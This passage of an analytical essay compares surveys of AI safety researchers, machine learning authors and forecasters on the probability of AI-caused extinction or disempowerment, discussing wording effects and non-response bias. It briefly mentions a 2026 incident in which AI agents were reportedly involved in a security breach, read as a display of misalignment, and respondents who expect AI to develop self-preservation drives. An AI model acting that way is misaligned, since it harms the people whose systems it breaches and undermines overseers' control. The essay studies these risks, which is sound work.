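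It is somewhat surprising that the link isn't stronger, since less time to prepare is a common reason to expect a bad outcome, and later AGI leaves less time before 2100 for one to occur. But nearly all of these people expected AGI within about twenty years, so their timelines varied too little to explain much of the difference in their risk estimates. They must have disagreed mainly about what would happen after AGI arrived, or about what counts as disempowerment.

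### Which risks deserved more resources

Respondents then said whether the existential risk community should put more or fewer resources into each of several kinds of risk, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The clearest result was for AI-enabled human takeover, in which a group of people uses AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Its mean score was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. "Better futures", meaning work aimed at making the long-term future go well in addition to preventing catastrophe, had a mean of +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover had a mean of −0.14.

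Respondents were judging the value of additional money or work, so their answers don't show that they thought misaligned AI was the smaller danger. A person can think misalignment is the largest risk while believing that it already receives most of the attention. One respondent said that their answers focused mainly on which problems seemed most neglected.

The scale was also ambiguous. A commenter named Jan guessed that some attendees wanted every area to grow, while others assumed a fixed budget and considered how to divide it. With a fixed budget, more for one area means less for another, and misaligned AI is an obvious area to cut if it receives the most. The organisers called the slightly negative result perhaps the most surprising one for this audience, but Jan did not find it surprising at all. I think Jan is right, since a mean of −0.14 is close to zero and a few people who assumed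 a fixed budget could have produced it.

The average also combines opposing views. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The first group may see alignment as more urgent because there is less time to solve it, but respondents were not asked for their reasons.

Respondents also chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and relations between China and the United States ranked highest, while technical AI safety research ranked tenth of 14, chosen by 15%. Some attendees made similar points in memos they wrote for the Summit. The organisers reported broad agreement that risks from AI that does what its owners want could be as important as misalignment.

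The headline figure from the Summit survey is not a usable estimate of the total risk from AI, even for the people who took the survey. The danger for which most respondents wanted more resources was human takeover, but the question about risk may have excluded it, because a dictator with obedient AI would leave humanity under human control. Some respondents may have included permanent dictatorship in their probability while others left it out.

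### Whom the organisers invited

Jan's more serious objection was about who had received the survey. Jan wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, which Jan named after effective altruism, Constellation and Trajan House. Constellation and Trajan House are shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford where many people in the movement have worked. Jan estimated that this group accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. According to Jan, the organisers' reading list included several widely read memos in which prominent people called for more attention to AI-enabled human takeover. Jan thought it was an echo chamber to then poll the attendees and report that leaders in the field agreed.

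Ollie Rodriguez, who ran the survey, agreed that the organisers had selected for certain beliefs, as one would expect at an event about existential risk. He also agreed that some talks and popular memos had emphasised human takeover, and that some people had read those memos before answering. But he thought the influence was smaller than Jan implied. The organisers had recommended particular memos only at first, then soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos arguing for more work on risks from aligned AI received many votes, while some of the organisers' own choices received fewer. He also believed, without having the full data, that many people had filled in the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda.

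The votes suggest that attendees found the memos convincing, but convincing memos are also more likely to change people's answers, which weakens the point about votes. The point about timing is stronger. If the organisers kept the dates of the responses, they could test it by comparing people who answered before the memos circulated with people who answered later. This part of the dispute is mainly about the resource question, since a memo on human takeover is less likely to have changed someone's probability of extinction or disempowerment by 2100.

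Richard Ngo, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, thought that Rodriguez had misunderstood the complaint about invitations. He listed five groups that care about existential risk but don't share the views Jan described: people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers, people around Anthropic, and researchers who study how many AI systems and human institutions affect one another. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were "decently" represented.

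Ngo worried more about averaging. He considered only a few people in each group to be real thought leaders, and said that any gathering as large as the Summit would mix their answers with those of many others. He would have judged the diversity of the invitations by whether they included the strongest critics of the consensus from each group, and guessed that the Summit would get a middling score. Labenz and Thomson's announcement partly supports his doubts about the label. In 2023 a committee of eight advisers chose some of the guests, and about 25 other people recommended less well-known ones. Labenz and Thomson wrote that the event was not an attempt to gather those doing the most valuable work. The organisers may have changed the method by 2026, when they described respondents as "leaders and key thinkers".

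Inviting a more varied group could have raised or lowered the result. If the Summit survey had included ten more people with an average estimate of 80%, the same as MIRI's respondents to Question 2 in 2021, its mean would have risen from 34% to about 41%. Including more academic machine learning researchers would probably have lowered it. The 25% median is best understood as the view of one influential part of the field.

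### Conjecture's staff survey

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, found much higher figures when it surveyed its own staff in April 2023. *Conjecture internal survey* (Sala, 2023) reports 23 responses to two questions. The first, which reused wording from the AI Impacts surveys of machine learning researchers, asked for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second asked for the probability that AI would cause such an outcome for any reason, including deliberate misuse.

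| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through loss of control | 70% | 59% |
| For any reason | 80% | 71% |

Nobody gave either event a probability below 10%, and most people gave both a probability above 60%. Unusually, the means are lower than the medians, because a few low answers pulled them down.

Every catastrophe that counts under the first question also counts under the second, so a consistent person cannot give the second a lower probability. This makes Conjecture's pair of questions easier to interpret than Bensinger's, in which each event could happen without the other. For one person,

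P(any reason) − P(loss of control) = P(AI causes the catastrophe without a loss of control).

Someone who answers 60% and 75% therefore gives a 15% probability to catastrophes such as a war in which obedient AI weapons kill everyone. The means can be subtracted in the same way if the same people answered both questions, and the difference here is about 12 points. On average, Conjecture's staff attributed roughly a sixth of the risk from AI to misuse and other causes that don't involve a loss of control. Respondents to the 2020 survey gave such causes a much larger share, but that survey also counted futures in which humanity merely used AI badly.

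Sala suggests that one employee who gave the second question a higher probability than the first probably misread something. Such an answer is consistent, however, so the report has presumably swapped the two questions. The report also gives 22 answers for each question, although at least one question should have fewer, because one person rejected the premise and two others skipped one question each. An error of one or two people would hardly change the medians.

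The report's title and charts also refer only to human extinction, although both questions included disempowerment. The questions had no time limit, and Sala suspected that most people were thinking of roughly this century.

One reader argued that the figures would probably look much the same whatever the danger was. As the reader remembered it, Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, put the probability of doom at around 90% and had founded the company to work on alignment in case AGI arrived soon. People who join such a company are likely to share its leader's views, and the reader said that similar answers from AI staff at Facebook would be much stronger evidence. That argument seems right, but the survey is still a good record of what people at one safety company believed, and another reader praised Conjecture for making these beliefs public.

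### AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed a broader group in 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes about 125 respondents, nearly all of whom found the survey through a LessWrong post. They included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

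Respondents first described themselves and their work, then took personality and moral psychology tests, and finally rated statements about the field on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". No question asked for a probability of catastrophe, so the survey has no figure to compare with the Summit's 25%.

Respondents generally disagreed both that the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrived and that current research covered the range of plausible approaches well. More than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically.

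These answers about whether the field is on track cannot be converted into a probability of catastrophe. One researcher might put the chance at 70% because nobody knows how to control advanced AI. Another might put it at 5% because AGI is decades away and the field will have found better methods by then. Both could disagree that the field is on track today. So could a third who thinks current research is poor but expects governments to stop development in time.

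Berg and colleagues also asked alignment researchers to predict each other's answers. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years but thought most of their colleagues did. They were also more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. A respondent who deferred to what they believed their colleagues thought would therefore raise their own estimate of the risk of catastrophe. By contrast, the readers who forecast Bensinger's results had mostly guessed too low.

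One reader, who had started the survey and given up, doubted that the sample represented the field. The reader suspected that a long questionnaire from a little-known company would attract junior people with more time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents were receiving funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. It had also offered to donate $40 to a safety organisation for each eligible respondent to the survey, which took about 15 minutes. The funding and experience figures show that most respondents were working on alignment, but not whether they were typical of the field. The response rate can't be calculated because the survey was shared in an open post, with no list of recipients.

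### Other surveys and interviews

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, an interviewer spoke to 17 AI safety experts to find out which views were common, which were disputed and which only a few held. Interviews let people explain what they mean by a term such as disempowerment, and Clarke thought they might have suited the field better than his survey. But 17 interviews are too few to estimate a median for the field.

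*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts about the reasons for their disagreement. It included experts outside the safety community, and it is more useful for explaining why their views differ from safety researchers' than for tracking what the safety community believes. Before the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who help run the effective altruism movement, the organisers surveyed their guests on topics including how to divide resources among causes and how closely the movement and AI safety should be connected.

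### Is there a trend?

The surveys since 2020 that asked for a probability produced these results:

| Date | Respondents | Event | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| May 2021 | 43 people at or around safety organisations | Drastic loss of value because AI does not do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
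| April 2023 | 22 employees of Conjecture | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, for any reason | 80% | 71% |
| February 2026 | 59 Summit attendees | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

The medians in the table are not good evidence that worry rose sharply until 2023 and then fell, because the 2023 figure comes from a single company, Conjecture. It is fairer to compare that figure with one organisation in the 2021 survey. The five respondents who named MIRI as their affiliation had a median of 70% on the question in the table, the same as Conjecture's median for loss of control. The match is partly luck, since only five people answered and the questions were worded differently, but such high figures were not new in 2023.

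The Summit median is fairly close to the 2021 median, but opinion could still have changed a lot in the five years between them, because the surveys used different questions and chose recipients differently. The Summit question included causes other than AI, which should raise the answers, and left out futures in which people stay in control but lose much of what they could have had, which should lower them. Chance also adds some uncertainty, since the Summit mean has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

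The surveys also reached different people. Only about 40% of AE Studio's respondents had been in the field for two years or more by 2024, so most of them had joined after the 2021 survey. If the field's median changes, that may be because newcomers hold different views, not because anyone changed their mind. To distinguish between these explanations, an organiser would have to ask the same people again. CEA could start by repeating the Summit question at later meetings and reporting separately on people who had answered it before, but no comparable results from earlier Summits seem to be public.

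There also seems to be no published survey of the safety community from after the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI were involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rodriguez thought that this and related incidents resembled a scenario from an earlier forum post, in which AI publicly displays misalignment without causing an existential catastrophe. He noted that many people in AI safety seemed to have responded to the incidents. It is unknown whether they also changed their probability estimates, and the 25% from February is too early to show any such change.

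## How do these estimates compare with those of machine learning researchers and forecasters?

Machine learning researchers generally give lower probabilities than safety researchers, and forecasters chosen for their accuracy give much lower ones. When AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading machine learning venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, the median was 5% in October 2023 and 10% in December 2024. The Summit's attendees gave 25% for a broadly similar event. A group of forecasters chosen for accuracy gave 0.38% in 2022, though for extinction alone. These gaps reflect both real disagreement and differences in the questions asked.

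### The 2023 survey of machine learning authors

AI Impacts has surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the 2023 survey, which was the largest. They invited around 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Of these, 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%, and 95% of participants finished the survey.

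This survey chose its sample very differently from the safety surveys. Researchers qualified by publishing a paper, whatever they thought about the dangers of AI, and nobody had to judge who belonged to the field. Most respondents were not specialists in the risk, and only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

Respondents answered two questions about very bad outcomes. For the first, they assumed that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, they estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The organisers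 randomly gave each person one of three wordings of this question. One specified that the cause was humans' inability to control advanced AI, and another set a limit of 100 years.

| Event | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
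| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | – | 41% |

The 16.2% comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the general wording. The journal article shows the means for the three wordings only in a bar chart. It also describes the shares inconsistently, once as people who gave "at least" a 10% chance and once as people who gave more than 10%. "At least" must be correct for the loss-of-control wording, because the median was 10%, which would be impossible if 51% of people had answered more than 10%.

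### What the wording changed

The loss-of-control wording covers only some of the catastrophes in the general wording, so its probability should be lower, but its median was twice as high. The organisers assigned the wordings at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and the difference is probably due to the wording, chance or both.

The median's doubling from 5% to 10% overstates how much the answers changed. Most people give round numbers, and many of the answers near the middle were 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents answering 10% or more passes half. That share rose from 47% to 51%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

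The means show a larger inconsistency. The mean was 9% for an extremely bad outcome given high-level machine intelligence, but 16.2% for extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. If extinction or disempowerment would require high-level machine intelligence and count as extremely bad, the first figure should be at least as high as the second. Some respondents may have thought that weaker AI could also destroy humanity. The question format probably mattered too, since the first question had respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, which meant leaving room for good ones, while the second asked only about a single catastrophe.

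Framing had a much larger effect on answers about timing. The aggregate forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047, but "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, reached 50% only in 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. In addition, people who gave the year in which the probability would reach 50% put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a date 34 years away.

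Grace and colleagues accept that when seemingly unimportant changes in wording have large effects on forecasts, this is evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. The four medians for risk, however, all fell between 5% and 10%. This is reasonable evidence that a typical machine learning researcher did not consider the danger negligible, but much weaker evidence that 5% describes their opinion better than 3% or 12%.

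### The December 2024 survey

The most recent results come from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. A Hungarian business news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that the organisers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

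On the general wording, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When the organisers combined the 1,489 answers to all three wordings, the mean was 18.2%. Of those answers, 51% were 10% or more and 26% were 25% or more.

The median for the general wording therefore doubled in 14 months, but again the underlying change was modest. Combining the three wordings in the same way for 2023 gives

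(1,321 × 47% + 661 × 51% + 655 × 41%) ÷ 2,637 ≈ 47%.

The share of people who saw at least a 10% chance rose from about 47% to 51%, which was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. The mean for the general wording rose by about two percentage points. Saying that researchers had become twice as worried would be badly misleading.

Machine learning researchers have not grown steadily more worried. Their median estimate for the probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share answering 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%, while the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. At least in that year, these researchers as a group did not treat faster progress as a reason to expect a worse outcome.

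The 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so they cannot reflect the events of 2026. They also probably underrepresent the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies have been publishing less at the six venues. Other evidence about those companies is thin. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, and found that the academics were more sceptical that AI would cause explosive growth in its own capabilities. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Among those interviewed,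 Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda put it at no less than 10%. But Palisade approached people through its own contacts and interviewed a disproportionate number from safety teams, so these figures cannot substitute for a survey.

### Are the AI Impacts results biased?

Critics have objected to who paid for the surveys, how the organisers worded the questions and who chose to answer. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025.

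Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on existential risk, paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace wrote that money for this kind of work had been easy to find, so she and her colleagues had little reason to please anyone. Much of the money went to respondents, who received $50 each, and she thought it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias only to introduce bias for a funder. This is a good response to a charge of deliberate distortion, but a weaker one to the milder suspicion that organisers and funders who share a view of the world will find the same questions natural. The best protection against that is the public release of the 2023 questions and anonymised answers, which lets critics check for slanted wording.

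Grace conceded that the three questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much probability respondents gave to literal extinction. Some of the written comments mentioned other outcomes, and Grace said there was some evidence that extinction made up only a small part of the combined probability. Headlines in January 2024 nevertheless left out disempowerment. According to Scientific American, they were all variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

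Grace rejected another objection, that people who answer 5% may really mean a tiny fraction of a percent. This objection comes from the experiment in which college graduates' estimates fell about 600,000-fold after they saw examples of unlikely events. She argued that someone who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also noted that if most people's first answers were wild overestimates, further thought should lower them, but researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures than those who had not. Both arguments are sensible, but repeating the experiment on machine learning researchers would provide better evidence.

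The last objection is that people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and human extinction first appeared on the third page of questions. Few respondents dropped out after starting. Grace found the same median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so AI safety enthusiasts can't be responsible for that figure.

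The comparison does not rule out the opposite problem, that sceptics stayed away. Grace inferred from a very small informal poll that about 10% of non-respondents might have had reasons connected to their opinions. If they would all have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, sceptics would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which Grace reports is still 5%. But on the question about long-run outcomes, 42% of respondents answered below 5%, so the median would drop below 5% if about one non-respondent in six would have answered 0%.

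The bias could also make the estimates too low. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was higher among those who did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of this type may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. In AI, that optimism can mean expecting the technology to become powerful soon, to turn out well, or both.

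In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one commenter complained that such a broad group could hardly all be experts. Another replied that the organisers had set out to survey machine learning researchers and had never claimed that these researchers were experts on risk. That reply is correct, so the results are good evidence about what people who build AI systems believe, but only indirect evidence about whether the danger is real.

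### What forecasters expect

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought subject experts together with superforecasters, people who have shown unusual accuracy on earlier questions about world events. There were 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 general experts on existential risk. Grace and colleagues give the medians for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

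| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.1–0.75% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times that of the superforecasters. Participants in the tournament spent months exchanging arguments, but the two groups' estimates hardly converged. This suggests that the disagreement doesn't come from one side not having heard the other's case.

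The general experts are the group most like the safety community, but their median of 4.75% is far below the community's usual 10% to 30%, probably in large part because the question covered only extinction. The Oxford poll of 2008, 14 years earlier, asked another small group of people interested in existential risk almost the same question, about extinction from AI by 2100, and their median was 5%.

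Nobody will be able to score these forecasts for decades, whereas the superforecasters got that name by accurately forecasting questions that were resolved within a few years at most.

More recent forecasts show that superforecasters take the risk of AI disasters seriously. In May and June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster on its regular panel gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, so the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about a disaster of this size. In 2022, the two groups disagreed about whether a disaster could grow to cause human extinction. However, the 2022 and 2026 results came from different panels, and some people may also have changed their minds in those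 four years.

### The results side by side

The table lists the main surveys of all three groups. For the safety surveys, the last column gives lower limits calculated from the medians, interquartile ranges and individual answers that the organisers published.

| Survey | Event | Time limit | Sample frame | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 survey | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | Safety and governance researchers | 10% | 23% | At least 50% |
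| 2021 survey, Question 2 | Drastic loss of value because AI does not do what its deployers intended | None | People at or around safety organisations | 30% | 40% | At least 86% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | AI experts | 3% | – | Under 50% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | Superforecasters | 0.38% | – | Under 50% |
| Conjecture, 2023 | Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Staff of one safety company | 70% | 59% | 100% |
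| AI Impacts, 2023 | Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Authors at six venues | 10% | – | 51% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | Authors at six venues | 5% | – | 41% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Authors at six venues | 10% | 18.3% | 51%, all wordings combined |
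| Summit survey, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Summit attendees | 25% | 34% | At least 75% |

The 2023 loss-of-control questions from Conjecture and AI Impacts are the only pair in the table with the same wording. Conjecture's staff gave a median of 70%, and the machine learning authors in the AI Impacts survey gave a median of 10%. The wording can't explain a difference that large, but the higher figure comes from a single safety company.

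The Summit question and the 100-year AI Impacts wording are the next best match. Both combined extinction with disempowerment, and their deadlines were within a few decades of each other. The medians were 25% for the Summit question and 5% for the AI Impacts wording. Two differences should raise the Summit's figure: its question included every cause, and it did not require the disempowerment to be as severe as extinction. The later general AI Impacts wording, with a median of 10%, was used closer in time to the Summit survey but has no deadline. Safety researchers probably think such a catastrophe is more likely than machine learning researchers do, but "five times more likely" would be far too precise.

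The estimates from the tournament's AI experts and the machine learning authors are also fairly comparable. The experts gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, and the authors gave a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. The authors' figure should be a little higher because it covers a broader event and a longer period, so there is no sign of a real disagreement.

The other pairs are poor matches because Clarke's definition included futures in which humanity keeps control of AI but uses it terribly, and Bensinger asked about lost value, which someone who thinks extinction unlikely could still consider very likely.

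Some recent results measure something other than the probability of existential catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts, organised by researchers at MIT, judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to be more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But an event costing more than $100 billion would count as a catastrophe, and humanity would recover from that. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small online poll from October 2026 in which 9.7% of 103 researchers expected AI to have an extremely negative long-term effect. That figure is close to the 9% mean in the 2023 survey, but it is the share of people who thought such an effect the most likely result, and a person who saw a 30% chance of it could easily have chosen another answer.

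### How many people take the risk seriously?

The groups appear to differ more in their medians than in the share of people who put the risk at 10% or more. The median for Question 2 in Bensinger's 2021 survey was 30%, six times the 5% median among machine learning authors for the general wording in 2023. But at least 86% of Bensinger's respondents and 47% of the authors answered 10% or more, a ratio of less than two to one. The Summit median was two and a half times the authors' median in December 2024, while the shares answering 10% or more were at least 75% and 51%.

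This is partly because a share cannot exceed 100%, so once about half of one group gives estimates at or above a threshold, another group's share cannot be much more than twice as large. The groups differ more clearly at a higher threshold. An estimate of 25% or more came from 26% of machine learning authors, compared with at least half of the Summit's attendees.

The medians, however, obscure a split among machine learning researchers. Many see almost no danger, a view that few people in the safety surveys hold, while many others agree with the specialists. At most six of the 43 people who gave single figures in the 2021 safety survey answered below 10% on Question 2. Roughly half of machine learning authors answered below 10%, and the other half gave answers that would not have been unusual at a safety organisation. On the question about long-run outcomes, about two in five machine learning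 authors answered below 5%.

The means lead to the same conclusion, since high answers raise a mean more than a median. The authors' mean in December 2024 was 18.3%, not far below the 23% that safety and governance researchers gave in 2020 for a broader event. The superforecasters are the exception, with a median so low that the typical member can't be said to share the concern about extinction.

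A person can also take a risk seriously without ranking it first. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 72% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. But 83% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% might well name something else, such as deepfakes, because they are already happening.

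### When different groups answer the same question

Müller and Bostrom asked several groups the same questions at the same time, in 2012 and 2013, which is the cleanest way to compare them. Astral Codex Ten reported that philosophers of AI and others in speculative fields gave estimates of around 20%, while technical researchers gave around 7%. Differences in wording can't explain this gap. The gap between specialists and other researchers therefore predates modern chatbots and isn't simply a product of the safety surveys' broader definitions.

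People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can differ even more from machine learning researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a Harvard audience's answers to a slightly modified version of the general AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60% and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the machine learning authors in 2023. The Harvard respondents chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and they answered more than two years later. Those differences alone could hardly explain a tenfold gap in medians, so the gap probably also reflects the kind of person who attends such an event.

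Field tried to find out how the beliefs of people who worry about AI differ from those of people who don't. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his own LinkedIn contacts and fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme. The response rate was about 10%, and he analysed 111 responses. He first asked respondents how well they knew four technical terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, read a short passage about AI and rated the statements again. He had drawn the statements from objections AI researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews.

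The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents tended to see AI as a controllable tool, which would have no goals of its own and which people could always turn off. Others saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent, which would develop a drive to preserve itself. The average ratings before the reading show how far safety researchers were from everyone else:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
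| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

On average, all three groups agreed with the statement in the last row, as did 77% of the whole sample, even though 43% thought that catastrophic risks were overstated. As in the AI Impacts surveys, many researchers who doubted the high estimates still considered the subject worth attention.

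The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. The most concerned were slightly less familiar with the machine learning terms. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, and it is central to many arguments about loss of control. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit with the 37% who reported knowing at least a little.) One third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name.

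Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts better would be a good start in persuading sceptics, but the correlation does not show this. Reading about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it, and those who find the subject implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought more about the risks also gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, but the median among those who had thought little about them was still 5%.

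Field's group of safety researchers was also tiny. All nine of its published averages are whole numbers divided by seven, which suggests that it had only seven members. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme, where Field himself was a fellow. On some statements they differed so much from academics and industry staff that a bigger sample would probably show a difference too, but such a small group, mostly from one programme, can't represent the safety community.

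## How far do selection and non-response distort the results?

A survey of safety researchers can show what the safety community believes, and people also cite it as evidence of how large the risk is. Non-response can distort the picture of the community's beliefs, because researchers who ignored the survey may hold different views from those who answered. Selection into the field can distort the estimate of the risk. If people became safety researchers because they already expected a catastrophe, their answers could exaggerate the danger even if they all responded.

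### How much the missing answers could change

The mean for everyone who received a survey depends on the people who answered and the people who did not:

mean of all recipients = r × mean of respondents + (1 − r) × mean of non-respondents

The response rate, r, was 38% in 2021, so non-respondents have more weight than respondents in the mean for all recipients. Nobody knows the non-respondents' average estimate, but it must lie between 0% and 100%, which limits how high or low the overall mean can be. The table is based on the assumption that everyone who returned a survey answered the question.

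| Question | Answered | Mean of respondents | If the rest average 0% | If the rest average 5% | If the rest average 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021, Question 1 | 44 of 117 | 30% | 11% | 14% | 74% |
| 2021, Question 2 | 44 of 117 | 40% | 15% | 18% | 77% |
| 2020, existential catastrophe due to AI | 75 of 135 | 23% | 13% | 15% | 57% |

The extremes aren't realistic, since nobody in the 2021 survey answered below 1.9% or above 98%. An average of 5% among non-respondents is more plausible and would cut both 2021 means by more than half.

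The 2021 medians are even less reliable, because 73 of the 117 recipients did not reply. If all 73 had answered 1%, the median for all recipients would have been 1%, whatever the other 44 answered.

Whatever the non-respondents believed, a substantial minority of the people Bensinger sent the survey to were seriously worried. Thirty-four people, or 29% of all recipients, gave Question 2 a probability above 10%, and 18 (15%) gave it at least 50%.

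Non-response could explain why the mean for Question 2 was so much higher in 2021 than in 2020. If the 73 non-respondents would have averaged 13%, the mean for all recipients would have been 23%, the same as among Clarke's respondents. But the non-respondents would have to be far less worried than the colleagues who replied, whose mean was 40%.

### Are the people who did not answer different?

The error that non-response causes in a published mean is the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the difference between respondents' and non-respondents' average answers. If non-respondents would have averaged 10 percentage points lower, the 2021 means are about 6 points too high and the 2020 mean is about 4 points too high.

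The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) warns against treating a low response rate as proof of bias. Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, compiled 59 studies of non-response and found very little correlation between the non-response rate and bias. The Pew Research Center's usual five-day survey had a response rate of 25%, and a slower, more rigorous version reached 50%. The two gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven.

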